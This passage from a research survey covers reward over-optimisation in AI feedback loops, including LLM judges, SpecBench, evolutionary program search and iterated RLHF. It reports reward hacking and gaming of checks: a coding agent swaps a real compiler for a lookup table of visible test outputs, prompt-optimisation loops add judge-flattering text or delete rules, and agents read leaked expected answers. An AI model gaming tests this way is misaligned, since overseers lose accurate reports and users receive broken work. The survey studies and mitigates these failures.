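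Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 score each version without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the readers'. The conversation itself therefore seems to have inflated the judge's scores, perhaps because the judge could see the author following its advice. Pan and colleagues suggest instead that the author and the judge come to favour essays that exploit the blind spots of the model they share, but the fresh copy should have overrated such essays too.

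That can't be the whole explanation either. Pan and colleagues let each copy see either one or three earlier rounds. The judge's scores diverged from the readers' when both copies saw the same number of rounds, and more so with three than with one. When the two copies saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, even though the judge could still see its own advice. With only 23 essays per setting, some of this pattern may be chance. In any case, scoring each version in a new session is a simple precaution that would have removed most of the inflation here.

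The problem was milder with GPT-4. Its judge also overrated the revised essays, but the readers' scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling.

### Newer models as writer and judge

A feedback loop can produce improvements that people notice. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026), three annotators compared 40 pairs of stories without knowing which story in each pair was the revision, and each annotator preferred the revised story more often than the original.

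*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) reports the most detailed test with current models. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each found a dataset, analysed it with code and wrote a paper about it. A grader scored the project on 26 items, and the writer revised it twice. Every model graded projects by all seven models, including its own.

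On average, a model scored its own final project about 9 percentage points higher than the other six models did. The strongest models scored their own work lower than the others did, Opus 5.5 by 7 points and GPT-6 Sol by 3, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own 37 points higher. Part of this is because some models score more strictly in general, since the models that were generous to themselves were generous to everyone. Still, the results don't suggest that a strong model inflates its scores just because it wrote the work.

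Agreement between graders is weaker evidence that the work is correct. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well, and had every model grade each copy. Only one fault, replacing the real data with simulated data, lowered the scores substantially. A feedback loop could therefore raise the scores from all seven graders while leaving the other six kinds of fault in place.

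### Wrong answers that fool other judges

A fresh copy of the judge was enough to expose the inflated essay scores, but this precaution fails when the loop changes the model's weights. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school maths problems with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The same model judged the answers without an answer key, and training made it more likely to write the kind it accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

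Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The accepted wrong answers were clean, short and arithmetically wrong. The judge still accepted 72% of them when told to recompute the result, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was given. It could solve 93% of the problems itself, but seeing a plausible answer swayed it. This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match exactly, so it would be hard to use for judging a letter.

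How far a judge can overstate accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. If 20% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything overstates accuracy by 80 points, the maximum possible. When Zhou let the model reason step by step on a related set of problems, it was right about 84% of the time, and the gap between judged and actual accuracy was only 9 points. Difficult tasks, where developers most want a feedback loop, therefore leave the most room for overstatement.

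Zhou found the same pattern in best-of-N without any training. When a small judge model chose among 16 programs, the gap between its acceptance rate and the true success rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

True quality plateaus in Zhou's runs, but it can fall with longer training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on its own yes-or-no verdicts long after accuracy had stopped improving. The reward kept rising, but accuracy dropped sharply because the model had found ways to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Including correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the drop.

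### SpecBench

For coding agents, the proxy reward is usually a test suite, which the agent can run any number of times. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a suite overstates the quality of the finished program. Their 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000.

Each task has a written specification and two test suites. The agent sees the first, which tests features separately. For a database, for example, one test joins two tables and another groups rows. The hidden suite combines the features, as in a query that joins two tables, groups the result and filters the groups. An average task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. A reference program passes both suites, so the tests don't contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

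gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

They tested Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, three programs that let a language model edit files and run commands, under three search strategies:

- **Linear** revises the latest version each time and returns the last one.
- **Autoresearch** also revises in a chain, but keeps the version with the best visible score so far.
- **AIDE** builds a tree of versions and branches out from the most promising one.

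In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely, and no strategy was safest for every agent. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores under all three strategies. Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode, which ran several other models, had its largest gap with AIDE.

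Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though the relation is loose (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, which builds search tools of this kind, and three of the four also co-wrote the paper that introduced AIDE. This calls for caution mainly about their comparisons between strategies. However, the results don't make AIDE look good, and the worst failure the researchers describe in detail comes from an AIDE run.

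### More steps, and keeping the best version

The gap didn't close as the agent continued, which suggests that it didn't come only from unfinished work. In typical runs, it stayed above zero throughout, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps. It often grew among the worst tenth of runs too.

The gap between the visible and hidden scores can grow even as the program improves. If the visible score rises from 50% to 95% while the hidden score rises from 40% to 60%, the gap grows from 10 to 35 points. The gap alone therefore doesn't show whether the true reward is falling.

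The hidden-test score clearly fell in one AIDE run, where Codex was building a C compiler. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version didn't compile anything. Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The new program looked up each input in the table and printed the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it.

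This case shows why keeping the best-scoring version can help or do harm. If a revision breaks a working feature, the visible score usually drops too, and keeping the earlier version undoes the damage. Autoresearch keeps the best-scoring version, and its gap was flatter in typical runs than those of the other two strategies. But once a lookup table scores 97%, it can't be replaced by a real compiler at 53% or any other genuine improvement that scores below 97%.

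In an earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, agents had up to 100 steps to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of each program by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with it. After 10 steps, the share of tasks that improved on the visible score was 26 percentage points higher than the share that improved on the hidden score. After 100 steps, the gap was 58 points. Some of these cases may be harmless, because speeding up a small part of a large system may not measurably change the speed of the whole.

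In the same study, the agent was periodically asked to review its own history for signs of exploitation. When each new best score triggered a review, the share of these tasks with visible gains but no hidden gains fell from 79% to 59%. On a second benchmark, the same rule raised that share from 44% to 65%, so self-review is not a reliable fix.

### Inability or exploitation?

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", but an agent with limited skill would have a gap even if it didn't exploit the tests. Suppose every feature in its program works in 95% of uses. A test of one feature then passes 95% of the time, while a test that needs ten features to work together passes only 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the time. The gap is 35 points. Larger programs have more features to combine, so a gap that grows with program size doesn't prove exploitation either.

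Some of Zhao and colleagues' evidence suggests that the models failed through inability. Weaker models had larger gaps, and when the researchers read through the generated programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Most failures came from features that worked separately but not together, or from unusual inputs. In one case, which they say was not deliberate, a database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had produced.

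The most direct test added combined-feature tests to the visible suite. If an agent can write the better program but has no reason to, the extra tests should close the gap between its visible and hidden scores. On the database task the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that the agent had lacked the incentive. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved, which suggests that those combinations were hard for the agent. Even the database result is uncertain, because that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth 9 points, and harder visible tests can shrink the gap by lowering the visible score.

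A gap can appear even when a program was never optimised against the visible suite. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, using a different collection of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, and the collection used to develop it contained only valid ones. These error checks make up 61 of the 299 hidden tests for this task, so the hidden suite does more than combine features from the visible one.

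The gap is therefore best read as how much visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the reason, and it is a poor estimate of how often agents cheat. A developer who relies on the visible tests will overrate the program whether the agent exploited the tests or was unable to complete the task, but the remedies differ. Better tests can remove an exploit, while inability calls for a stronger model or a smaller task.

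### Judges that guide self-improvement

Some companies use feedback loops to improve an AI system's instructions. One model rewrites the instructions, a judge scores the results, and the loop keeps the new version if the score rises. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops, mostly for contract review. It is one engineer's account of proprietary systems, with 9 to 100 test cases per task, so it shows how these loops can fail but not how often.

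One of these loops raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, as described earlier. Its rewritten instructions told the system to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of terms the judge rewarded. Wahi points out elsewhere that this kind of exploit persists. A shared instruction affects every later answer, while a letter that exploits the grader affects one tenant.

A feedback loop can also exploit errors outside the judge. In one case, a loop meant to bring a judge's ratings closer to human ones replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then lacked the ratings the scoring program needed, so the program filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's own ratings, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the placeholder. In another case, a data error had marked a contract without mandatory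 tax clauses as acceptable. The system correctly objected to the contract and lost points for it, so the loop deleted the tax rules from the system's instructions.

The highest scores came from agents that found the expected answers in files left over from earlier tests. These agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases, while the same system scored 68.1% without access to the files. Across six sets of cases, every run with access scored 100%, and runs without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

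Wahi also tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software directories until its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, it matched 51.9%. If the 15 are part of the 54, as the description implies, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting to the small set probably explains much of the drop. But engineers produced the reference ratings for the 15 and a model produced those for the other 39, so the two sets of ratings may also differ in reliability.

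### Program evolution that exploited its evaluator

Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs, has a language model modify the high-scoring ones, and adds good results to the population. It puts strong pressure on the evaluator, because one mistaken high score can make a bad program the parent of many others.

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete record of over-optimisation in a feedback loop. They searched for a program that decides which entries to keep in a language model's KV cache, the memory that stores information about the text the model has read. This cache can become very large, and the aim was to choose the entries so that the model lost as little accuracy as possible.

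Two of four early runs scored 95.6, the same as a model that deletes nothing. Both programs lacked the code to keep only the best entries, so they ranked the entries and then returned all of them. The evaluator didn't check how many they had kept. When Poudel and colleagues repaired the two programs and deleted 88% of the cache, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best program from the wider project scored 84.6 in the same test.

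The same error did more damage in a longer run. After 1,073 rounds, the best program was genuine and scored 90.7. By round 1,264, a program that kept everything had replaced it with a score of 95.6, and the search did not retain the genuine program. The change was in a part of the code that comments marked as off limits, but the search software neither passed this rule to the model nor enforced it. A careless edit that the score rewards is enough to cause this, even if the model doesn't intend to cheat.

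*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes exploitation of the evaluator as a frequent failure in practice, though it doesn't give a rate. It followed 11 mathematicians who ran over 2,300 experiments in three months with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system. One mathematician recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." In one case, the system created a new kind of list and redefined its "length". A model that checked each experiment's design in advance caught many familiar loopholes, but new ones still appeared during the search.

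### Telling progress from a loop that fits its scorer

A rise in the score is meaningful only if it exceeds the grader's own variation. When Alexander had the same grader score the same project three times, the scores differed by almost 4 points on average. About half of the changes between the second and third rounds were smaller than this variation. Scoring each version several times, each time in a new session, separates these changes from larger ones.

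The developer should also check whether the feedback caused the rise. Alexander's writers reached 78% with feedback and 74% when they revised without it. These figures exclude Haiku 4.5, which improved mainly because graders told it that it had invented its data. The other models supplied both scores. Much of the apparent learning from a grader may simply come from having more time to work.

Cases the loop never sees give stronger evidence, if there are enough of them. In Wahi's largest test, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi thinks this close match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged system could move the result by one case, so a hidden set this small can reveal a collapse but can't confirm a modest gain.

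Some scores are suspicious because they are too high. For example, a program that deletes 88% of a memory shouldn't score as well as one that deletes nothing. Wahi tests for this deliberately by adding a case that no system can pass legitimately, such as one whose expected answer is a meaningless punctuation mark. A perfect score then shows that the answers leaked to the system. The test can miss answers that flatter the judge, because flattery can raise a score without making it perfect.

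When a score jumps suddenly, it is worth inspecting the answer itself, as with a C compiler that shrinks from 7,900 lines to 2,900 while its score nearly doubles. The mathematicians mostly looked at pictures of what their programs had constructed, which was quicker than reading the code, and ran short trials before long ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a separate agent to inspect each program and bar suspected exploits from becoming parents of later programs, though this agent can also misjudge them.

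Saving every version also helps. The real compiler and the genuine program from round 1,073 were better than what replaced them, and the readers preferred some earlier essays to the final ones. Scoring the saved versions on the hidden measure shows when quality stopped rising and lets the developer go back to an earlier version. A fair test of the chosen version then needs new hidden cases.

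## Correcting the reward while it is being optimised

Going back to an earlier version undoes the damage from a wrong score, but the grader will repeat the error in the next run. In the loops described so far, the generator received its scores or a critique as feedback and wrote another draft, while the reward usually stayed frozen. A developer can also use feedback to correct the reward, by having someone check how good the top-scoring answers really are and retraining the grader on the resulting labels.

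The developer might ask a housing adviser to review the letters to a landlord that the grader scored highest. If the adviser marks the ones full of legal threats as poor, a grader retrained on those marks should rank such letters lower. The model that writes the letters doesn't have to change.

### Why the labels should come from the top

Suppose the developer draws 512 letters and can pay for 32 labels. If the developer picks letters at random, on average only two of the 32 will be among the grader's top 32, which are the top 6% of scores. Best-of-100 takes its winner from that 6% in 99.8% of cases, so random labels mostly show how well the grader scores letters that selection would rarely return. Labelling the top 32 instead shows how well the grader scores the letters in the range that winners come from, and is also most likely to expose a bad letter with a high score.

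Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove a similar result for training that maximises reward minus a KL divergence penalty of strength β. If ranks run evenly from 0 to 1, training weights each rank u in proportion to e^(u/β). At β = 0.1, a mistake at the top counts about 150 times as much as the same mistake in the middle. They calculate that a grader which orders only the best 10% of answers correctly soon does almost as well as a perfect one. But their calculation assumes that the grader never places a bad answer in that top 10%, which a real grader would have to learn.

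Top answers are rare in ordinary samples, so developers are tempted to collect them from a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward model trained naively on that model's answers may learn superficial features instead of quality. Best-of-N avoids this problem because the base model has already written the answers that need labels.

### Choosing programs by running them or by looking at them

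Reddy and Karmakar (*Proof-Carrying Cognition*, 2026) tested relabelling on programs so small that finding the true reward takes almost no compute. Each of their 60 tasks had a hidden program of four steps, drawn from six operations such as adding 1, doubling and squaring. A candidate's true reward was the share of eight test inputs on which its output matched the hidden program's.

They compared two verifiers. One executed each candidate and so measured the true reward directly. The other was a simple statistical model that used only a candidate's length, its operations and its pairs of adjacent operations. They fitted this learned verifier to 1,000 random programs per task with known true rewards.

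A single random program had a true reward of 0.079. With the execution-based verifier, the true reward of the chosen program rose steadily to 0.831 at N = 2,048. With the learned verifier, it peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.104, although the verifier's score kept rising. Both verifiers chose from the same kind of pool, so the sampler did not cause the fall. The learned verifier's choice had 64% of the true reward of the best available program at N = 16, but only 13% at N = 2,048.

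Reddy and Karmakar repeated the test with ten operations and about 10 billion possible programs. The same kind of learned verifier levelled off, scoring 0.191 at N = 256 and 0.184 at N = 4,096, a difference that chance could explain. A stronger learned verifier was still improving at N = 4,096, where it reached 0.357. The fall in the first test was therefore limited to a weak verifier in a very small world.

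### The correction loop

In the small world, they then corrected the learned verifier as follows:

1. Draw 512 programs.
2. Score them with the learned verifier and take the top 32.
3. Execute those 32 and record their true rewards.
4. Add the results to the verifier's training data, refit it and start again.

Over ten rounds, the true reward of the selected programs rose from 0.154 to 0.306 with the corrected verifier, but fell to 0.125 with a frozen one. The corrected verifier's average error on the programs it selected shrank by about a quarter.

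The improvement is large in relative terms, but 0.306 means that a selected program still matched fewer than three of the eight test inputs on average. Counting the original 1,000 labels, the loop used 1,320 executions per task, whereas the best-of-N results imply that executing 512 random programs and keeping the best would give at least 0.33. Correcting a learned verifier makes sense when collecting true labels for every answer is impractical and what the verifier learns also applies to later prompts.

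Correction also helped in the larger world. After 12 rounds, the weak verifier reached 0.312 with correction and 0.180 without it, and the strong verifier reached 0.358 with correction and 0.272 without it.

Reddy and Karmakar also attacked the verifiers with three search methods that changed a program step by step to raise its score. Against a frozen verifier, the final program's score exceeded its true reward by about 0.26 to 0.28. Regular correction cut this gap to 0.04 or less, even against a search that moved to unlabelled kinds of program after each refit. Correction improved the programs less than it improved the accuracy of their scores. Against that last search, it raised true reward from 0.206 to 0.279, while searches guided by execution reached about 0.6 or more.

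### Top-ranked labels against random ones

To find out which programs are worth labelling, Reddy and Karmakar fitted a verifier to 500 random labels and then added more. They measured the true reward of the programs it selected as a fraction of the best available, averaged over a range of N. Adding 150 labels on the programs the verifier currently ranked highest gave 0.617, compared with 0.595 from adding 1,500 labels on random programs. In the larger world, 300 labels on top-ranked programs beat 3,000 on random ones. Labelling the programs whose scores were most uncertain hardly helped, so the advantage came from labelling the programs the verifier selected.

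The advantage disappeared on real code, where one verifier had to judge human-written Python programs for hundreds of different problems. With 720 labels, top-ranked labelling scored 0.147 and random labelling 0.170, and an even mix of the two did no better than top-ranked labels alone. These scores are so low that the differences may mean little, but they don't support a tenfold saving. Reddy and Karmakar ruled out a weak starting verifier as the explanation. They now suspect, but haven't tested, that labels on selected answers correct the scores of those answers while disrupting the ranking elsewhere.

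Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give a theoretical reason to keep some breadth in the training data in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. They analyse reward models trained on comparisons between the best of N answers and another answer from the same set. A larger N makes each comparison clearer but leaves fewer comparisons among middling answers, so the model has less data linking the worst answers to the best. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the main constraint. In a correction loop, it makes sense to add the top-ranked labels to the older, broader data, as Reddy and Karmakar did.

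The correction must also be able to change the ranking. Reddy and Karmakar rescaled a judge model's scores to match test results and cut its average error on new problems by 30%, but a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can't change which answer is selected. Showing the judge a list of its past errors in the prompt made its scores less accurate. A small model fitted to the test results, using the judge's score and features of the code, cut the error on selected answers by 59%. It didn't improve the selections, partly because the judge's first choice was already perfect on 34 of the 40 problems.

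### Repeated rounds of RLHF

Developers who train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) have long retrained their reward models between rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied whether this reduces over-optimisation. They used instructions from AlpacaFarm and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. Each round had three steps:

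1. The latest model writes pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marks the better answer in each pair.
2. These labels train a new proxy reward model with 70 million parameters.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a 410-million-parameter model to raise the proxy reward.

The experiments ran for four rounds, in most cases with eight random seeds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. The gap between proxy and gold scores then narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

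The result depended on three choices:

| Choice | Most reliable option | How the alternatives did |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for training the reward model | All rounds together | The latest round alone, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, helped less |
| Reward model to optimise | The latest one | Averaging it with earlier ones made little difference, though combinations came closer to the best results with 160-million-parameter reward models |
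| Model to start each round from | The original one | Continuing from the latest model failed to recover from over-optimisation, while starting part of the way back improved steadily but stayed behind |

The source of the labels mattered as well as their number. Using all the labels means having four times as many by the fourth round, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces over-optimisation. But using only the latest round's labels also prevented the collapse, even though that round had no more labels than the first. This comparison is a little weaker than the others because that option had only four seeds.

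All of this concerns training, which changes the model's weights and can move it hundreds of nats. Best-of-N moves the distribution of answers by about 10 nats even at N = 60,000, so a collapse at 200 nats is little evidence of when selection will fail. Selection also involves no choice of starting model, because best-of-N always draws from the unchanged base model, which amounts to the most reliable option in the table. Collecting new labels on the answers that the current reward favours, while keeping the old ones, should carry over to selection.

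### When new labels don't repair the reward

Repeated feedback can be slow to correct a reward. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), RLHF amplified a bias until nearly every answer showed it. In each later round, GPT-4.1 ranked fresh answers to 2,560 new prompts, the new labels joined the old ones, and training restarted from the initial model. Wolf and colleagues found these choices most reliable. The bias grew as before in the second and third rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less only in the fifth. By then, the overall quality of the model's answers was also improving less.

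In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), retraining a reward model on the exploits that the researchers had discovered did not prevent over-optimisation. The reward model's accuracy on its test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. Test-set accuracy is weak evidence about the top scores, but the small change gives no sign that the reward model had learned much. In counselling and creative writing, it helped to leave the reward model unchanged and subtract explicit penalties instead. The system updated these penalties as new exploits appeared during training.

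A reward model may also be too simple to learn the correction. For example, a grader might score letters only by length, along a straight line, when the best length is 200 words. Most of the base model's letters have 50 to 150 words, so the grader learns that longer is better and selects the rare letter of 400 words. In new labels on letters of about 400 words, shorter letters score higher. If the developer refits the grader to those labels alone, it will select the shortest letter in the pool. No straight line peaks at 200 words, so the grader needs a more flexible formula, however many labels the developer adds.

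Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a related danger in training. The model's current answers determine the data for the next reward model, but ordinary RLHF does not account for this effect. They show that the model can then exploit a blind spot in the reward model in a way that makes retraining reinforce it. In their small-scale tests, this was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward. They add a penalty for answers that would steer the next reward model in the wrong direction, which prevented the problem in simple simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

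### Answers that took many attempts

A loop can also corrupt itself if it treats the verifier's own verdicts as true labels. Many developers train a model on answers that a verifier has accepted, and sample more often when a problem is hard. As the mathematics of pass-or-fail verifiers showed, an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong when right answers are rare. *Mining or Synthesis?* estimates how rare they are from the number of attempts. If the first accepted answer comes on attempt N, the simplest estimate of the share of answers that pass is 1/N. If ε is the share of wrong answers that pass, the accepted answer is then wrong with probability

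ε(N−1) / (1−ε)

up to a maximum of 100%. With ε at 5%, an accepted answer is wrong 5% of the time if it took two attempts, 37% if it took eight and 79% if it took 16.

To measure the effect, the researchers sampled up to eight solutions per maths problem from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A program accepted a solution if its final answer matched the reference. Three mathematicians with PhDs then reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing how many attempts each problem had needed. Two judge models reviewed 1,000 from each group.

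| Attempts needed | False positives found by mathematicians | By a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | By a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

A false positive here can be a matching answer reached by unsound reasoning, which partly explains why the rates are so high. The rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance, but the simple formula predicts a larger one. With ε set to about 22% to fit the first row, the formula predicts that every answer accepted on the fifth attempt or later is wrong. Problems differ too much for one attempt count to reveal the true pass rate. The judge models found the same trend but missed at least half of what the mathematicians caught, so their labels would be a poor substitute.

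Training on such answers feeds the errors into the next round. When the researchers trained a Llama model on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions with N = 16, accuracy fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. With an alternative method, accuracy rose from 19.8% to 22.2%. This method drew two solutions and, if both failed, had the model correct one using the reference answer. The researchers also replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". With N = 16, the loop found a solution that matched the false answer in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% at N = 2.

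These results don't show that a small N is safe in general. With the corrupted references, accuracy after four rounds was 12.7% at N = 2 and 19.1% at N = 16, because the smaller samples also contained fewer correct solutions to learn from. With clean references, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better at N = 16 than at N = 2.

### Labels that the proxy cannot supply

More data from the same verifier can't expose its errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for training with a fixed pass-or-fail verifier. The verifier could accept the same answers in two worlds, one where they are all right and one where some are wrong. Training would produce the same record of answers and verdicts in both, so a monitor that uses only this record can't tell the worlds apart. An automatic adjustment based on the record also can't guarantee fewer accepted errors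 without losing correct answers. The developer therefore needs some labels from another source, which the paper calls audits.

They tested this with a small Qwen model that had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. Ordinary training ended with 99.4% of answers accepted and 2.2% correct. When audits identified which accepted answers were correct, and a correction steered training away from the wrong ones, 97.2% of answers were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers still gave 95.2%. The method corrects the training step and leaves the verifier unchanged. The task has only one obvious exploit, so auditing a quarter may not be enough in messier settings.

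Reddy and Karmakar compared sources of labels more directly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short Python programs, using a simple learned reward. In two of the four runs, they refitted the reward every 25 steps to new labels on 10% of the model's recent programs. Training had already pushed the model towards programs that scored highly under the reward, so these samples were comparable to the top-ranked samples in best-of-N. The labels came from a judge model in one run and from executed tests in the other.

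| Reward used in training | Final score from that reward | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, frozen | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Learned, refitted to a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Learned, refitted to test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Test results directly | 0.460 | 0.460 |

Refitting to the judge's labels prevented much of the collapse, and refitting to test results prevented more. The judge's labels differed from the test results by 0.32 on average, so refitting to them corrected one proxy with another. But each row is a single run, so the gap between the two refitted runs could be partly luck. Even in the run that used test results directly, the true reward ended well below its earlier peak, so over-optimisation can't explain all of the decline in the other runs.

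### Keeping pace with the search

New labels help only if they arrive before the search has settled on an error. In Reddy and Karmakar's small world, a step-by-step search against a frozen verifier reached its highest score within about 15 of 250 steps and stayed there. Best-of-N optimises less strongly against the grader, but each refit changes which answers score highest, and a larger N reaches scores that earlier labels may not have covered. The developer therefore has to label the new top-scoring answers after a refit or an increase in N.

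Refitting the proxy reward on a fixed schedule is safer than waiting for its measured error to rise, at least until there is a better signal of when to refit. Reddy and Karmakar tested whether the error on newly labelled programs could serve as that signal during training. Over 15 refits, its rank correlation with the gap between proxy and true reward was only 0.06.

Any loop that keeps its best answer so far also has to rescore that answer when the grader changes, or an answer that the old grader overrated will stay in first place. In the larger world, one search kept comparing new candidates with the score that its current program had received before the refit. The corrected verifier gave lower scores, so no candidate could beat the old one and the search stalled. It ended at a true reward of 0.207, no better than the 0.211 it reached with a frozen verifier. When Reddy and Karmakar rescored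 the current program after each refit, the same search reached 0.282.
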